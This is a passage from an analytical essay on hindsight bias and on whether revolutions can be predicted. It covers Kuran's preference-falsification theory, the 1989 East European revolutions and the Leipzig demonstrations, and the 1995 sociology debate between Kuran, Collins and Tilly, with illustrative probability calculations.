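Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues closely repeated his experiment on whether people can ignore an outcome they already know. With 890 people, they found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists would call moderate. They also repeated an experiment on judgments about the future from Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977), and found an effect of 0.40 with 608 people.

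Seda, Fatori and Batistuzzo (2025), in a study also titled *Hindsight Bias*, had less success when they repeated the same 1975 experiment with 431 people in Brazil. They registered their plan in advance and found no significant difference between people who knew the outcome and people who did not. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was only 0.12. Pinto (2024) also failed to replicate Fischhoff's result, but the two projects may not be independent, because both added questions about depressive symptoms and described their main finding in almost the same words.

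In *Preregistration and hindsight bias*, Hartmut Blank, Bernstein and colleagues tested whether researchers who record their predictions beforehand are less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that they expected their results. According to Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the team asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings had been. The answers had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether the presenters had registered their studies. Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general hindsight bias is. But the correlation would also be near zero if everyone had the bias and registration did nothing to prevent it. Registration is unlikely to correct researchers' memories if they don't reread their predictions.

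The large replication by Chen and colleagues makes it likely that hindsight bias is real, though its size seems to vary a good deal between groups. It is also much weaker than the certainty Kuran wanted to explain. In Fischhoff's 1975 study, only 2.1 percent of the probability estimates for a reported outcome were 100 percent. Most of his students thought the war could have gone differently, whereas Tocqueville, after years in the archives, thought chance had played no part in the revolution.

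### Experts and near misses

People who explain political events for a living have theories to protect. Tetlock (1998), in *Close-call counterfactuals and belief-system defenses*, studied how professional observers of world politics react to claims that history nearly took another course. They tended to reject such claims when accepting them would undermine their preferred explanation of the past, a defence Tetlock called "I was not almost wrong". But they welcomed near misses that could rescue their own failed forecasts, which he called being "almost right". Both habits were strongest in experts who scored high on a need for closure and simplicity.

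An expert who traces revolutions to deep economic forces might deny that colder weather in Petrograd in February 1917 could have saved the Tsar. But if the same expert had predicted a revolution elsewhere that never came, they might insist that it had been only a few days away.

Experts are sometimes right to reject a near miss, since if any of a dozen events could have brought down the Tsar, removing one would have changed little. Tetlock's evidence is more damaging because the experts' standards shifted with what they had to defend. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, Tetlock and Lebow (2001) found that experts strongly committed to a general law of history were more likely to reject near misses that threatened outcomes they had already explained. Kuran's theory gives small accidents a large role, so it should meet most resistance from scholars with a grand theory of revolution.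 His own followers may make the opposite mistake and see a possible revolution in every quiet country.

### Kuran on historians

Kuran blamed two mental shortcuts for making a revolution look inevitable afterwards. The first, the *availability heuristic*, is the habit of reasoning from whatever information comes to mind most easily. After a revolution, people most easily recall the signs that seem to point towards it, and which signs a historian recalls depends on the historian's theory. Marxists looking back at 1917 notice the strikes and overlook the wave of patriotic support for the Tsar that the war produced. Writers who attribute the Iranian revolution to disappointed expectations point to the decline in oil revenue after 1975. Kuran objected that some groups in Iran had felt deprived throughout the 1960s and 1970s. The economic shocks of the 1970s also hurt many people in Turkey, Brazil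 and India, where no revolution followed.

The *representativeness heuristic* is the habit of expecting causes to resemble their effects. It makes a ruler's misjudgment or a run of coincidences seem too trivial to explain why one country had a great upheaval and another did not. It also makes personal motives look unimportant. Gordon Tullock had noticed that historians write a great deal about what a nation gains by overthrowing a corrupt regime, and very little about the prospect of a job or the fear of being shunned. Revolutionaries add to this bias in their memoirs, where they prefer to stress their devotion to the common good.

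Later research supports part of this account. Roese and Vohs reported that hindsight bias grows stronger when people can construct a better story about an outcome. Surprising outcomes can also strengthen the bias, but only if people find an explanation that resolves the surprise. Revolutions are surprising and leave behind many explanations, so they should produce an unusually strong bias. No one appears to have tested this on historians of revolution, and Kuran supported his claims about them with examples rather than a systematic comparison of their books.

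A revolution also changes the evidence available to historians. In Fischhoff's experiments, all the students worked from the same description, whether or not they knew the ending. A historian of Iran, however, can read interviews, memoirs and accusations that nobody would have dared to publish in 1977. Much of this material is valuable because it records real discontent that observers at the time could not see.

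Kuran argued that many latecomers to a revolution backdate their opposition to the old regime. Someone who joined the crowd in the last week might claim to have secretly opposed the regime for ten years. If enough people do this, the country will seem to have been ripe for revolution long before it was. A historian who believed them would overestimate the earlier discontent even without hindsight bias.

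This is the main reason historians cannot escape the bias just by knowing about it. Even a historian who corrected perfectly for knowing the outcome would still have to rely on the same sources. People also seem unable to make that correction. Kuran cited Fischhoff's experiments as evidence that trained people can reduce the bias but not eliminate it, which overstates the results. Fischhoff had not trained the students to ignore the outcome, and those who tried reduced the bias by an amount that could have been chance. They had no way to check their answers, because it is hard to notice which facts began to seem important only after one learned the outcome.

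Tocqueville did better than most by choosing his sources carefully. He worked almost entirely from documents written before the revolution, including minutes of provincial assemblies, voters' instructions to their deputies, and confidential government files. When he used a later source, he looked for discrepancies with the earlier ones. He reported that French people of all backgrounds had tried to hide what they used to think.

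These precautions protected him against opposition that people claimed only afterwards, but he could still pick out, among thousands of old complaints, the ones that resembled what happened next. To guard against that, he would have needed to read the files of a comparable country that had no revolution and see whether its people complained less. Roese and Vohs recommend the related exercise of considering what else could have caused the outcome.

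Kuran's own theory needs the same caution. Stories of secret opposition are vivid and plentiful after a regime has fallen, and his theory leads readers to look for them. A historian who accepts every such story will exaggerate how much preference falsification there was, just as a Marxist may exaggerate the importance of strikes.

### What a collapse can teach

People are right to change their minds about a regime after it has fallen. Fischhoff and Beyth illustrated this kind of learning with an urn that contains an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After four draws, two red and two blue, the chance that the next ball will be blue is 50 percent. If it is blue, an observer should think blue was somewhat more likely than it had seemed, because the draw is evidence about what the urn contains.

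Hindsight bias can be a by-product of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Kreis, Hermann and colleagues, 2025) followed up a study in which people estimated the values of objects and then learned some of the true values. The participants' estimates for new objects improved, but they also remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been.

Invented numbers can show how much someone should learn from the fall of a regime. Suppose that 10 percent of calm-looking regimes are brittle, like Kuran's societies C and E, and that each brittle regime has a 5 percent chance of falling in any year. The other 90 percent are sturdy and have a chance of only 0.1 percent. Nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking. The chance that a calm-looking regime will fall in a given year is then

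0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.001 = 0.0059, or 0.59 percent.

Among 1,000 such regimes, about 5 of the 100 brittle ones fall in a year, and about 0.9 of the 900 sturdy ones. If all we know about a regime is that it has just fallen, the chance that it was brittle is

0.005 / 0.0059 ≈ 0.85, or 85 percent.

So an observer who thought before the fall that the regime was probably sturdy should now think it was probably brittle. A historian who writes that the regime was much weaker than it looked is drawing a sound conclusion.

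The 85 percent is the probability that the regime was brittle, given that it fell. It should not be mistaken for the regime's chance of falling that year, which was only 5 percent even if the regime was brittle. An observer who secretly knew that it was brittle would still have done well to bet on its survival.

Hindsight bias of the size that Fischhoff measured would raise a probability of 5 percent only to about 10 percent if it doubled the odds, and to about 16 percent if it multiplied them by 3.5, the largest effect in his experiments. Confusing the two probabilities misleads people far more, because they mistake a correct inference about the regime's weakness for a forecast that somebody should have made.

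### Inevitable sooner or later

A defender of inevitability could reply that the exact year is unimportant, because a brittle regime was going to fall eventually. With the same invented numbers, the chance of a fall grows as follows:

| Period | Brittle regime | Sturdy regime |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 40% | 1% |
| 20 years | 64% | 2% |
| 50 years | 92% | 5% |

The fall of a brittle regime is close to inevitable over 50 years but unlikely in any single year. In Kuran's terms, such a society has a low tipping point, and sooner or later some rumour, death or blunder will push it past that point. An observer could correctly predict the fall without knowing which decade it would come in.

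This defence works only if the historian who calls a collapse inevitable says within what period it had to happen. Over 3,000 years even a sturdy regime would have a 95 percent chance of falling, so "it would have fallen sooner or later" is true of every government and doesn't explain why particular ones fell.

It also requires the regime to stay brittle. Governments can reform, buy off their opponents or outlast a bad decade, and people who feign loyalty for years may become sincerely loyal. Suppose a brittle regime has a 5 percent chance each year of falling and a 5 percent chance of becoming sturdy. Then only half of the brittle regimes fall before they recover. None of those falls was inevitable, even in the long run, but historians who study revolutions see only the regimes that fell.

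A long calm makes a collapse even harder to foresee. If regimes do not become brittle or stop being brittle, the brittle ones gradually collapse and make up a smaller share of those that survive. After 20 quiet years, the chance that a surviving regime is brittle has fallen from 10 percent to about 4 percent, and its chance of collapsing in the next year has fallen from 0.59 to 0.29 percent. An observer is therefore right to grow more confident in the regime as the years pass, and will be more surprised if it then collapses.

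A collapse can therefore be inevitable sooner or later even if nobody could have foreseen when it would come. Kuran complained that nearly all explanations of the Iranian revolution suggested that it was "inevitable and, hence, predictable". Even if it was inevitable, it doesn't follow that it was predictable. An event can also be predictable without being inevitable, since a forecaster may rightly give it a 70 percent chance.

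Information can be useful even when a collapse cannot be foreseen. In the invented example, someone who could identify the brittle regimes would know that their risk of collapse in a given year was more than eight times the average. That might be enough reason to prepare, even though most warnings would not be followed by a collapse that year.

How foreseeable a collapse was also depends on when people had to judge. The CIA's assessment of the Shah may have been reasonable on the evidence of September 1977. By December 1978, after a year of growing demonstrations and strikes, the same assessment would have been much harder to defend. One collapse cannot show whether an analyst who had called it unlikely was careless or unlucky. Finding out would require many forecasts, each with a date and a probability that nobody could revise afterwards.

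## Eastern Europe in 1989 and the argument that timing cannot be known

Kuran published *Sparks and prairie fires* in April 1989. By the end of December, the communist parties of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and Romania had lost power or agreed to give up their monopoly on it. These revolutions became his main case. In *The East European Revolution of 1989*, Kuran (1991) asked whether it was surprising that everyone had been surprised, and *Now out of Never* set out the full argument a few months later. Eastern Europe was a fairer test than France, Russia or Iran because he had published the theory before the events, though he had not used it to forecast them.

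Small incidents set off the collapses. Hall (2000) listed several in *Theories of Collective Action and Revolution*. Hungary refused to send home East German tourists who did not want to return. Czechoslovak students marched in memory of a student whom the Nazis had killed fifty years earlier. Bulgarian environmentalists timed a protest for a visit by foreign delegates. In Romania, the authorities tried to evict a Hungarian pastor from his parish in Timișoara.

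Romania fits Kuran's theory especially well. In June 1989, Radio Free Europe counted 13 independent organisations in Bulgaria but only two inside Romania, and the leaders of those two were not publicly known. That spring, six former high-ranking communists had criticised the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu in an open letter, but no wider protest followed. The party congress unanimously re-elected him in late November, and he was dead a month later. More than 1,100 people died in the revolution. Hall concluded that the regime's structure better explains why it collapsed than when.

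Hall also thought extreme repression makes a government easier to surprise. If everyone believes the secret police control everything, few people dare to protest, but officials believe it too and grow complacent. Still, Romania's revolution should have surprised people less than East Germany's. News of the other revolutions reached Romanians through foreign broadcasts, and Timișoara was about 50 miles from both Hungary and Yugoslavia. By December, an observer had good reason to think Ceaușescu was more likely to fall than he had been in the summer.

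### What people expected

In May 1988, US intelligence agencies thought a serious threat to communist rule in Eastern Europe was unlikely within five years. Pollsters asked West Germans about reunification between 1951 and 1989. By the 1980s, most still wanted it but very few expected it soon. The polls are weaker evidence that people did not foresee the revolutions, since East Germany could have had a revolution and remained a separate state.

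The dissidents did not foresee the revolutions either. The Czech playwright Václav Havel had written in the 1970s about the hidden weakness of communist rule. Yet in late 1988, about a year before he became president, he could not say whether a new civil-liberties movement would become part of national life, bring results only in the distant future, or be suppressed by the police. In East Germany, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Before the Fall*, the protest movement began years before 1989 with no hope of toppling the regime. Its members wanted at most to make the country live up to its own ideals.

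A few people did expect communism to collapse. In a 1969 book, the Soviet dissident Andrei Amalrik asked whether the Soviet Union would survive until 1984. He thought a war with China would destroy it. He was right that the Soviet Union was weak, but it lasted until 1991 and broke up without such a war.

Kuran persuaded the Allensbach Institute, a West German polling organisation, to ask ordinary East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. The institute added the question to a survey it ran between 17 February and 15 March 1990. Only 5 percent said yes, and another 18 percent said yes, but not so fast. The other 76 percent said the revolution had come as a complete surprise.

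Hindsight bias probably lowered that last figure, but two other problems would push it up. The question was about a *peaceful* revolution, so someone who had expected a violent one could truthfully answer no. People who had served the old regime also had a reason to say that nobody could have known it was about to fall. Neither problem is likely to account for most of the 76 percent.

### Hidden views that pollsters did find

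Some people had information that the public lacked. The state-run Central Institute for Youth Research in Leipzig had surveyed young East Germans for years without publishing the results. Its director, Walter Friedrich, handed out tables of the results at a conference in February 1991, and Kuran used these tables in *Now out of Never*.

In 1983, 46 percent of trade-school students agreed without reservation that they were devoted citizens of East Germany. By October 1988 the figure was below 20 percent. The share who fully agreed that socialism would triumph throughout the world fell from half in 1984 to about a tenth in 1988. Attitudes had changed little between 1970 and 1985, so most of the decline happened within about three years.

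Students surveyed by a state institute probably exaggerated their loyalty, so the trend is more informative than any single figure. But the students may have become less loyal, or they may only have become less afraid to admit their disloyalty. Either change should have worried the government, since both bring a revolution closer in Kuran's model.

Other governments also collected opinions and hid them. Czechoslovakia's official polling bulletin carried a warning to researchers that it was "not even for your friends and acquaintances". In 1983 Henry Hart published surveys of how people from five East European countries would vote in free elections, and few of them chose the communists. The respondents were travelling in the West and were hardly typical, but they could speak more freely than people at home.

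Emigration also revealed private preferences. People who fled through Hungary in the summer of 1989 could show theirs without having to face the police in a public square. *Nonviolent Struggle and the Revolution in East Germany* names illegal departures and mass demonstrations as the two key causes of the regime's downfall. Anyone could see that many thousands wanted to leave, but it was much harder to tell how many of those who stayed would march.

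### Thirteen Mondays in Leipzig

Half a million East Germans had taken part in a revolt in June 1953, which the state put down by force. Lohmann (1997), in *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*, noted that mass demonstrations were then unheard of until the autumn of 1989. On 25 September people marched in Leipzig, a city of about half a million, and they marched again on each of the next twelve Mondays. Nobody counted the crowds exactly, and estimates differ, but they grew roughly as follows:

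| Monday in 1989 | Approximate turnout |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 to 8,000 |
| 2 October | 10,000 to 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 200,000 to 300,000 |
| 30 October | 300,000 |
| 6 November | More than 300,000 |

The Berlin Wall opened three days after the largest demonstration. Smaller crowds kept marching until 18 December.

This looks like a cascade, with each week's crowd bringing out people with higher thresholds. But the danger of marching also changed. On 9 October the state had thousands of armed men ready in Leipzig, and many marchers feared a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. The troops did not fire. A week later, people deciding whether to join knew that 70,000 others had marched and come home safely. We cannot tell from the turnout figures whether the size of the crowd or its safe return mattered more.

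People's thresholds for protesting also don't determine how the government will respond. The Chinese leadership had shown in June that a communist government could survive huge protests if it was willing to kill. Someone who knew every East German's threshold on 8 October would still have had to guess what officials in Leipzig and Berlin would do the next evening. Kuran's theory can accommodate this, because officials hide their doubts too and an order to shoot depends on many people obeying it. But the uncertainty then concerns a few hundred commanders and party leaders as well as millions of citizens.

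### What a crowd tells people

As *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) points out, both Kuran and Susanne Lohmann drew attention to how little people in an authoritarian state know about one another. For Kuran, a larger crowd mainly makes joining safer and more rewarding. Lohmann, in a 1994 article on the Leipzig demonstrations, instead treated turnout as a signal. Because marching is risky, it is believable evidence of how unhappy the marchers are, and others use it to judge how bad the regime is.

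On this view, a crowd of apparently ordinary workers and parents suggests that discontent is widespread, whereas the presence of known dissidents reveals little because they will protest against almost anything. People also compare the size of the crowd with what they expected. A turnout of 70,000 was astonishing on 9 October, but two weeks later it would have suggested that the movement was fading.

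Lohmann's account explains shrinking crowds better than Granovetter's model does. In Granovetter's model, a crowd that has grown to a stable equilibrium stays there if thresholds remain fixed. But the Leipzig crowds shrank after the Wall opened, and Lohmann identified five separate waves of protest between 1989 and 1991. In her account, protests signal how unpopular the government is, so crowds can shrink once everyone knows this.

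Kuran's argument also treats surprise as one cause of the revolution, because a crowd changes the most minds when it is much larger than people expected. If everyone had known for months that 70,000 people in Leipzig were ready to march, the march would have revealed nothing new about the extent of discontent.

### Did protesters overestimate their influence?

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp, with Peter Voss and Christiane Gern, asked people in Leipzig why they had joined the protests. In November and December 1990, they surveyed a representative sample of 1,300 residents and interviewed 209 members of opposition groups. Many respondents said they had believed their own participation would make a difference. Opp and his colleagues argued that people protest partly because they overestimate their influence.

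Lohmann objected that the survey could not distinguish an exaggerated belief from an accurate one. Lohmann also called the potential for hindsight bias "mind-boggling", since the respondents already knew that the protests had succeeded and might have answered differently if the revolution had failed.

Lohmann then used a small mathematical model to argue that people can have good reason to protest without exaggerating their influence. At least three of ten people must protest to bring down the regime. Everyone gains 1 if it falls. Protesting costs each person some amount between 0 and 1, all amounts being equally likely, and people know only their own cost. One person's participation is decisive if exactly two of the other nine take part. If everyone with a cost below c protests, then c must satisfy

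36c²(1 − c)⁷ = c.

The left side of the equation is the chance of being decisive, and there are three solutions, at 0, 0.036 and 0.282. The regime has no chance of falling in the first, about a 0.5 percent chance in the second and about a 57 percent chance in the third. So the same ten people, all judging their influence correctly, may face a negligible or a substantial chance of revolution, depending on what they expect of one another. Even someone who knew the group was in the third equilibrium could say little more than that the revolt might well succeed.

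Lohmann also found that overestimating one's influence does not always encourage protest. If people exaggerate it by 10 percent, the highest solution rises from 0.282 to 0.297, but the middle one falls from 0.036 to 0.032. This is less damaging to Opp than it seems, because the middle solution is an unstable equilibrium, the tipping point between no protest and a good deal of it. When it falls, people need to expect slightly less protest before joining becomes worthwhile, as Opp's theory would suggest.

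The model also becomes less plausible as the crowd grows. Suppose a revolution in a city of 500,000 needed exactly 70,000 marchers. The chance that one person would be decisive would then be at most about 1 in 600. For 70,000 people to march on that chance alone, with costs spread as in Lohmann's model, the benefit to each of them would have to be more than 80 times the highest cost anyone faced. Lohmann acknowledged that turnouts in the hundreds of thousands are the real challenge for this kind of theory. Most of the Leipzig marchers must have either overestimated their influence or had other reasons to march. In Kuran's model, one such reason is that people are tired of lying.

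In a reply to Lohmann, Opp argued that surveys reveal more about protesters' attitudes than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Based on surveys from 1990, he concluded that the protesters had overestimated their chances of changing the regime. But the regime did change, and we can't call their estimates too high without knowing what the chances really were. The claim that protesters overestimated their personal influence is easier to defend, because simple arithmetic shows that no single marcher was likely to be decisive.

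### Ten people and one bad day

Kuran used a simpler example in *Now out of Never* to show how a society can reach the brink of revolution without anyone noticing. It also has ten people, with thresholds given as percentages of the population:

| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at first | 0 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |
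| Threshold after the change | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 100 |

At first only person 1, who makes up 10 percent of the population, opposes the government, and nobody else will join until the opposition reaches 20 percent. Then person 2 has an unpleasant encounter at a government office, and her threshold falls to 10 percent. She joins, which brings the opposition to 20 percent, enough for person 3 to join. Each new member brings in the next until the opposition reaches 90 percent. Only person 10, whose threshold is above 90 percent, stays loyal.

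In a second society, person 3 has a threshold of 30 instead of 20. Person 2 has the same bad day and joins the opposition, but nobody follows her, so it stops at 20 percent. Before that day, the two societies looked identical, with one open opponent each. Historians would have a revolution to explain only in the first society, and a history of the second might not mention person 2.

The example departs from the 1989 paper, which argued that growing discontent could prepare a revolution but not start one. Here, one person's growing discontent does start a revolution, because an open opponent already exists and person 2 needs only one companion. In most of the earlier cases, nobody was willing to speak out alone.

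In the ten-person example, however, each person is a tenth of the population. East Germany had about 16 million inhabitants, and one person's encounter with a rude official would almost never decide its future. The equivalent in a large country is a small change that affects many people, such as a rumour or a rise in prices. A forecaster would need to know whether enough people with low thresholds were close together, rather than the mood of one woman.

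### Concealed preferences

Kuran identifies several obstacles to predicting revolutions, some more serious than others. The one he stressed most, that people conceal their private preferences, is practical. In the 1989 paper he wrote that a citizen could in principle discover other people's preferences by polling them. Citizens rarely do this because a poll takes time and money, while most of the benefit goes to others.

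The Leipzig youth surveys show that pollsters could learn something even under a dictatorship. But a dictatorship decides who may ask questions and who may read the answers. It can also punish honest replies, so the government, which is best able to run a poll, may get the least truthful answers. Guarantees of anonymity, interviews abroad and figures on emigration can reduce the problem but not remove it. Private preferences are still knowable, and a more open government could allow researchers to measure them quite well.

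### Unobserved thresholds

Thresholds are harder to measure. A survey can ask people how many others would have to march before they joined in, but many will never have thought about it. Their answer would depend on who was marching, whether the police were likely to shoot and what their families thought. Even a sincere prediction can be wrong, and nobody can check it until the situation arises.

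Predicting a first protest after decades of silence is close to impossible in principle, because people may not have a settled threshold for joining until they are standing at the edge of the crowd. Prediction becomes easier once protests are under way, because observers can see from each week's turnout what people will do at the current level of opposition. An observer in Leipzig had almost no evidence to go on as of 1 September 1989, but on 10 October could reasonably have expected a bigger march the following Monday, without knowing where the growth would stop.

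### Small differences with large effects

Even good measurements may not be precise enough to show whether a protest will grow. Suppose 1 percent of a country's people are already protesting. If more than 1 percent have thresholds of 1 percent or less, the protest grows, and if fewer do, it shrinks. A poll of 1,000 people would find, on average, 9 such people if the true share were 0.9 percent and 11 if it were 1.1 percent. Chance could easily shift either result by 3. Pollsters would need about 40,000 honest answers to tell the two shares apart with reasonable confidence.

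That is expensive but possible. The difficulty is deeper if people's thresholds vary from day to day by more than the difference that matters. Even a very large poll taken on Friday would then not establish what will happen on Monday. Chance events such as the weather, a broken-down police van or a false rumour add to the uncertainty. No forecaster could know all of these in advance, so predicting the exact date may well be impossible in principle.

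The sensitivity in Kuran's example is a strong argument against predicting the day of a revolt, but a much weaker one against estimating the risk. A forecaster who cannot tell whether the share is 0.9 or 1.1 percent may still know that it was 0.2 percent a year ago, and could rightly say that a revolt had become far more likely without being able to say whether it would start next week or in three years.

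### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also change what it predicts, by encouraging an uprising or prompting the government to prevent it. *On Occasion of the tenth anniversary of the Arab uprisings of 2011*, an essay in the communist theory journal Endnotes, goes further: "If revolutions could be predicted, they would never happen." It argues that governments would use any science of prediction to stay in power.

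This is too strong. East Germany's own youth institute recorded the collapse in loyalty, and the government fell anyway. A government may know about a danger and still be unable to remove it, especially if the only remedies are reforms that make opposition safer or violence that the army may refuse to carry out.

A forecast can be accurate even if people react to it. Suppose that a revolt has a 40 percent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and that the government's precautions reduce this by 0.6 percentage points for every point in the published figure. A forecaster who publishes 40 percent will be wrong, because the chance drops to 16 percent. But one who allows for the reaction can publish 25 percent and be right, because the precautions then reduce the chance by 15 points, to 25 percent. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast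 exists as long as people's reactions change smoothly with the published figure.

In a cascade, however, a small change in the forecast can make the chance of revolt jump. Suppose a revolt has a 5 percent chance if the published forecast is below 50 percent and a 90 percent chance otherwise, because people who see a high forecast expect others to join. A published forecast of either 5 or 90 percent would then be accurate, and by choosing between them the forecaster would help determine whether the revolt happened. Or suppose the government ignores any forecast up to 50 percent, leaving the chance of revolt at 80 percent, but responds to a higher one with a curfew that cuts the chance to 5 percent. Every forecast up to 50 percent is then too low and every higher one is too high, so no accurate public forecast is possible, even in principle.

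A forecaster can avoid this problem by keeping the forecast secret, provided that nobody acts on it. An intelligence agency in a distant country could do this, as could a researcher who seals a prediction in an envelope. The barrier therefore applies only to public forecasts that people believe, and only when their reactions jump in a way that makes the forecast wrong. An obscure academic's prediction would have had little effect on East Germany in 1989, whether or not it was right.

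### From tracking revolutions to expecting surprises

In 1989 Kuran had hoped that better surveys would soon show how close a society was to revolution, but in *Now out of Never* he predicted that revolutions would "inevitably" keep surprising the world. The East European revolutions had given him reason to be more pessimistic, since they had surprised dissidents, diplomats and career scholars of communism, and the most useful polls had been kept secret until it was too late. He concluded that people could understand how such revolutions happen without being able to predict when the next one would. To support this, he cited *The Pretence of Knowledge*, the Nobel lecture in which the economist Friedrich Hayek warned social scientists against claiming a precision they could not achieve.

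But the new evidence did not justify the word "inevitably". The main obstacles to prediction in Eastern Europe were secrecy and fear, which vary from country to country and can diminish. The Leipzig surveys partly supported Kuran's earlier hope, since a researcher with access to them in October 1988 could have seen that the regime was losing its young supporters. That researcher could not have named November 1989 as the date, but would have had good reason to disagree with the official forecasts of stability.

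The prediction is also easy to confirm if it means only that some future revolutions will surprise most people, since a single surprise anywhere would be enough. If it means that nobody will ever be able to give useful warning, it could turn out to be wrong. We can test this by comparing forecasts made beforehand with what happened, including in countries where no revolution occurred.

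## The dispute over predicting revolutions, 1995 to 2005

In 1989 many sociologists and political scientists believed that a science should predict events as well as explain them. Chazel (2003) says in *De la question de l’imprévisibilité des révolutions* that this is why the collapse of communism in Eastern Europe troubled them so much. In May 1995 the *American Journal of Sociology* published a symposium on prediction, with main articles by Kuran and the sociologists Randall Collins and Charles Tilly.

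Kuran defended his claim that hidden preferences would keep revolutions surprising, though he accepted that researchers could identify countries at higher risk. Collins thought prediction was possible with the right theory and accurate data, and gave his own forecast of the Soviet Union's break-up as an example. Tilly thought scholars should explain how political processes unfold rather than try to predict revolutions.

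### Collins and the Soviet Union

Collins wrote his forecast around 1980 and published it in a book in 1986, five years before the Soviet Union dissolved. It rested on a theory of how empires grow and decline. States with more resources than their rivals, counting those of their allies, tend to expand. So do states on the edge of a region, which have enemies on fewer sides. The blogger Ian Welsh, an admirer of Collins, gives Russia's position on the edge of Europe as an example. But a state that expands too far no longer has the resources to hold what it has taken, and Collins thought the Soviet Union had done so. In a later book, *Macrohistory*, he traced revolutions to financial strain at the top of the state rather than to discontent below.

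When the sociologist Edward Tiryakian questioned whether Collins had predicted the collapse, Sanderson (1995), in *re: collapse*, confirmed that he had. But Sanderson thought the success might have been luck, and was not convinced that Collins had the right explanation. *Macrohistory: criticism of the sociology in the long run* points out, as one reason for doubt, that the Soviet economy was stagnating and the army decaying before the country's foreign policy had obviously failed. Collins could answer that the cost of the empire had helped to cause the stagnation. The successful forecast doesn't show which explanation is right, because both lead to the same collapse.

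How much credit a forecast deserves depends on how likely it was to come true anyway. Collins claimed a precision of decades. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a large empire has a 2 percent chance of breaking up in any year. Someone who knew nothing else and predicted a break-up within 50 years would be right with probability

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64, or 64 percent.

A forecast that the Soviet Union would break up within 50 years had about a 64 percent chance of coming true by luck. Even if Collins's theory made a break-up in that period certain, the forecast's success would multiply the odds in favour of the theory by only 1/0.64, or about 1.6. A forecast of a break-up within five years would have had about a 10 percent chance of coming true by luck, so on the same assumption its success would have multiplied the odds by about 10. The Soviet Union did break up within about a decade of Collins's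 essay, but he cannot take credit for the timing because his forecast was not that precise.

Tom Hall, in *On collapse of USSR*, recalled Collins's view that world-systems theorists, who explain a country's fortunes by its place in the global economy, should also have predicted the collapse. Collins thought too many of them were too fond of the left to be critical. If he was right, some of the surprise in 1989 and 1991 came from scholars' political sympathies, not from Soviet citizens hiding their opinions.

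Collins and Kuran were also predicting different things. In a History News Network essay published after the Arab uprisings, Collins distinguished "state breakdown" revolutions from "tipping point" revolutions, in which peaceful crowds keep growing until the rulers lose their nerve and flee. Kuran's theory is mainly about tipping points. Eastern Europe had elements of both, since Soviet weakness made Moscow less likely to send troops to save its allies, which made protest safer. An observer could have followed the Soviet decline for years without having any idea how many people would march in Leipzig.

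### How far apart they were

*Charles Tilly's Revolutionary Process Theory* quotes a 1993 passage in which Tilly compared revolutions to traffic jams rather than solar eclipses. Eclipses recur on an exact schedule under fixed conditions, while traffic jams develop out of ordinary traffic for various reasons and vary in form and severity. He therefore rejected the search for a set of conditions that produces revolutions in all times and places. In the symposium he urged scholars to reconstruct the sequence of causes in each case and explain the links within it.

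His comparison leaves more room for prediction than he wanted. Drivers can't tell which car will brake first, but they know which roads jam at five o'clock on a Friday because they have seen hundreds of Fridays. Most countries, however, have had few revolutions or none. Scholars who explain only revolutions that have already happened also lose a check on their judgment. *Predicting The Past* (Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that economists, political scientists and psychologists regularly recommend testable predictions as good scholarly practice and a way to improve judgment.

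Three sociologists commented on the articles. Edgar Kiser asked what sociological theories can predict. He and Michael Hechter had argued earlier that a good sociological explanation needs a separate account of what motivates individuals. Kuran's theory includes one, but the motives it describes lead people to hide the information a forecaster needs, so better theories will not always bring better predictions. James Coleman discussed only Kuran and Collins, who disagreed most directly about whether prediction was possible.

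Alejandro Portes observed that sociologists had explained past revolutions persuasively but had been much worse at predicting new ones. He opened his comment with Leon Trotsky's account of Vienna in 1848, where the monarchy was on the run but no political force was organised enough to replace it. The Bolsheviks learned from this and were ready in 1917. Even someone who had correctly predicted the crowds in Vienna could have been wrong about who would rule afterwards, a difficulty that thresholds leave out.

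Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate four questions that the word "predict" covers:

| Question | A forecast someone might have made in 1980 | Who thought such forecasts possible |
|---|---|---|
| Whether | Communist rule in Eastern Europe will end one day | Kuran and Collins |
| Where | Poland is at higher risk of revolution than Sweden | Kuran and Collins |
| Within what span | The Soviet empire will break up within a few decades | Collins |
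| On what day | The Berlin Wall will open on 9 November 1989 | Neither |

Even the gap in the third row is smaller than it looks. A country at higher risk is one where a revolution is more likely within some period. For example, a country with a 5 percent risk each year will more likely than not have a revolution within 20 years. That is a forecast with a precision of decades, so if Kuran accepted that researchers can identify such countries, he could not reject every forecast of the kind Collins made. He could still doubt that anyone can measure the risk so well.

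The philosopher Daniel Little took a similar middle position. In *Modest predictions in history* (2009) he defended predictions that are small in scale, give likelihoods rather than certainties and assume nothing intervenes. In *Large predictions in history* (2013) he thought neither known mechanisms nor past trends offered a promising way to predict large historical changes.

Foran (1997) tried to predict where revolutions might occur, but not when. He named Zaire and, with a question mark, Egypt. Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, fell that same year, though to a foreign-backed rebel army rather than to crowds in the capital. Foran was right to list Egypt, but its president did not fall until 2011, 14 years later.

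### Keddie and Goldstone

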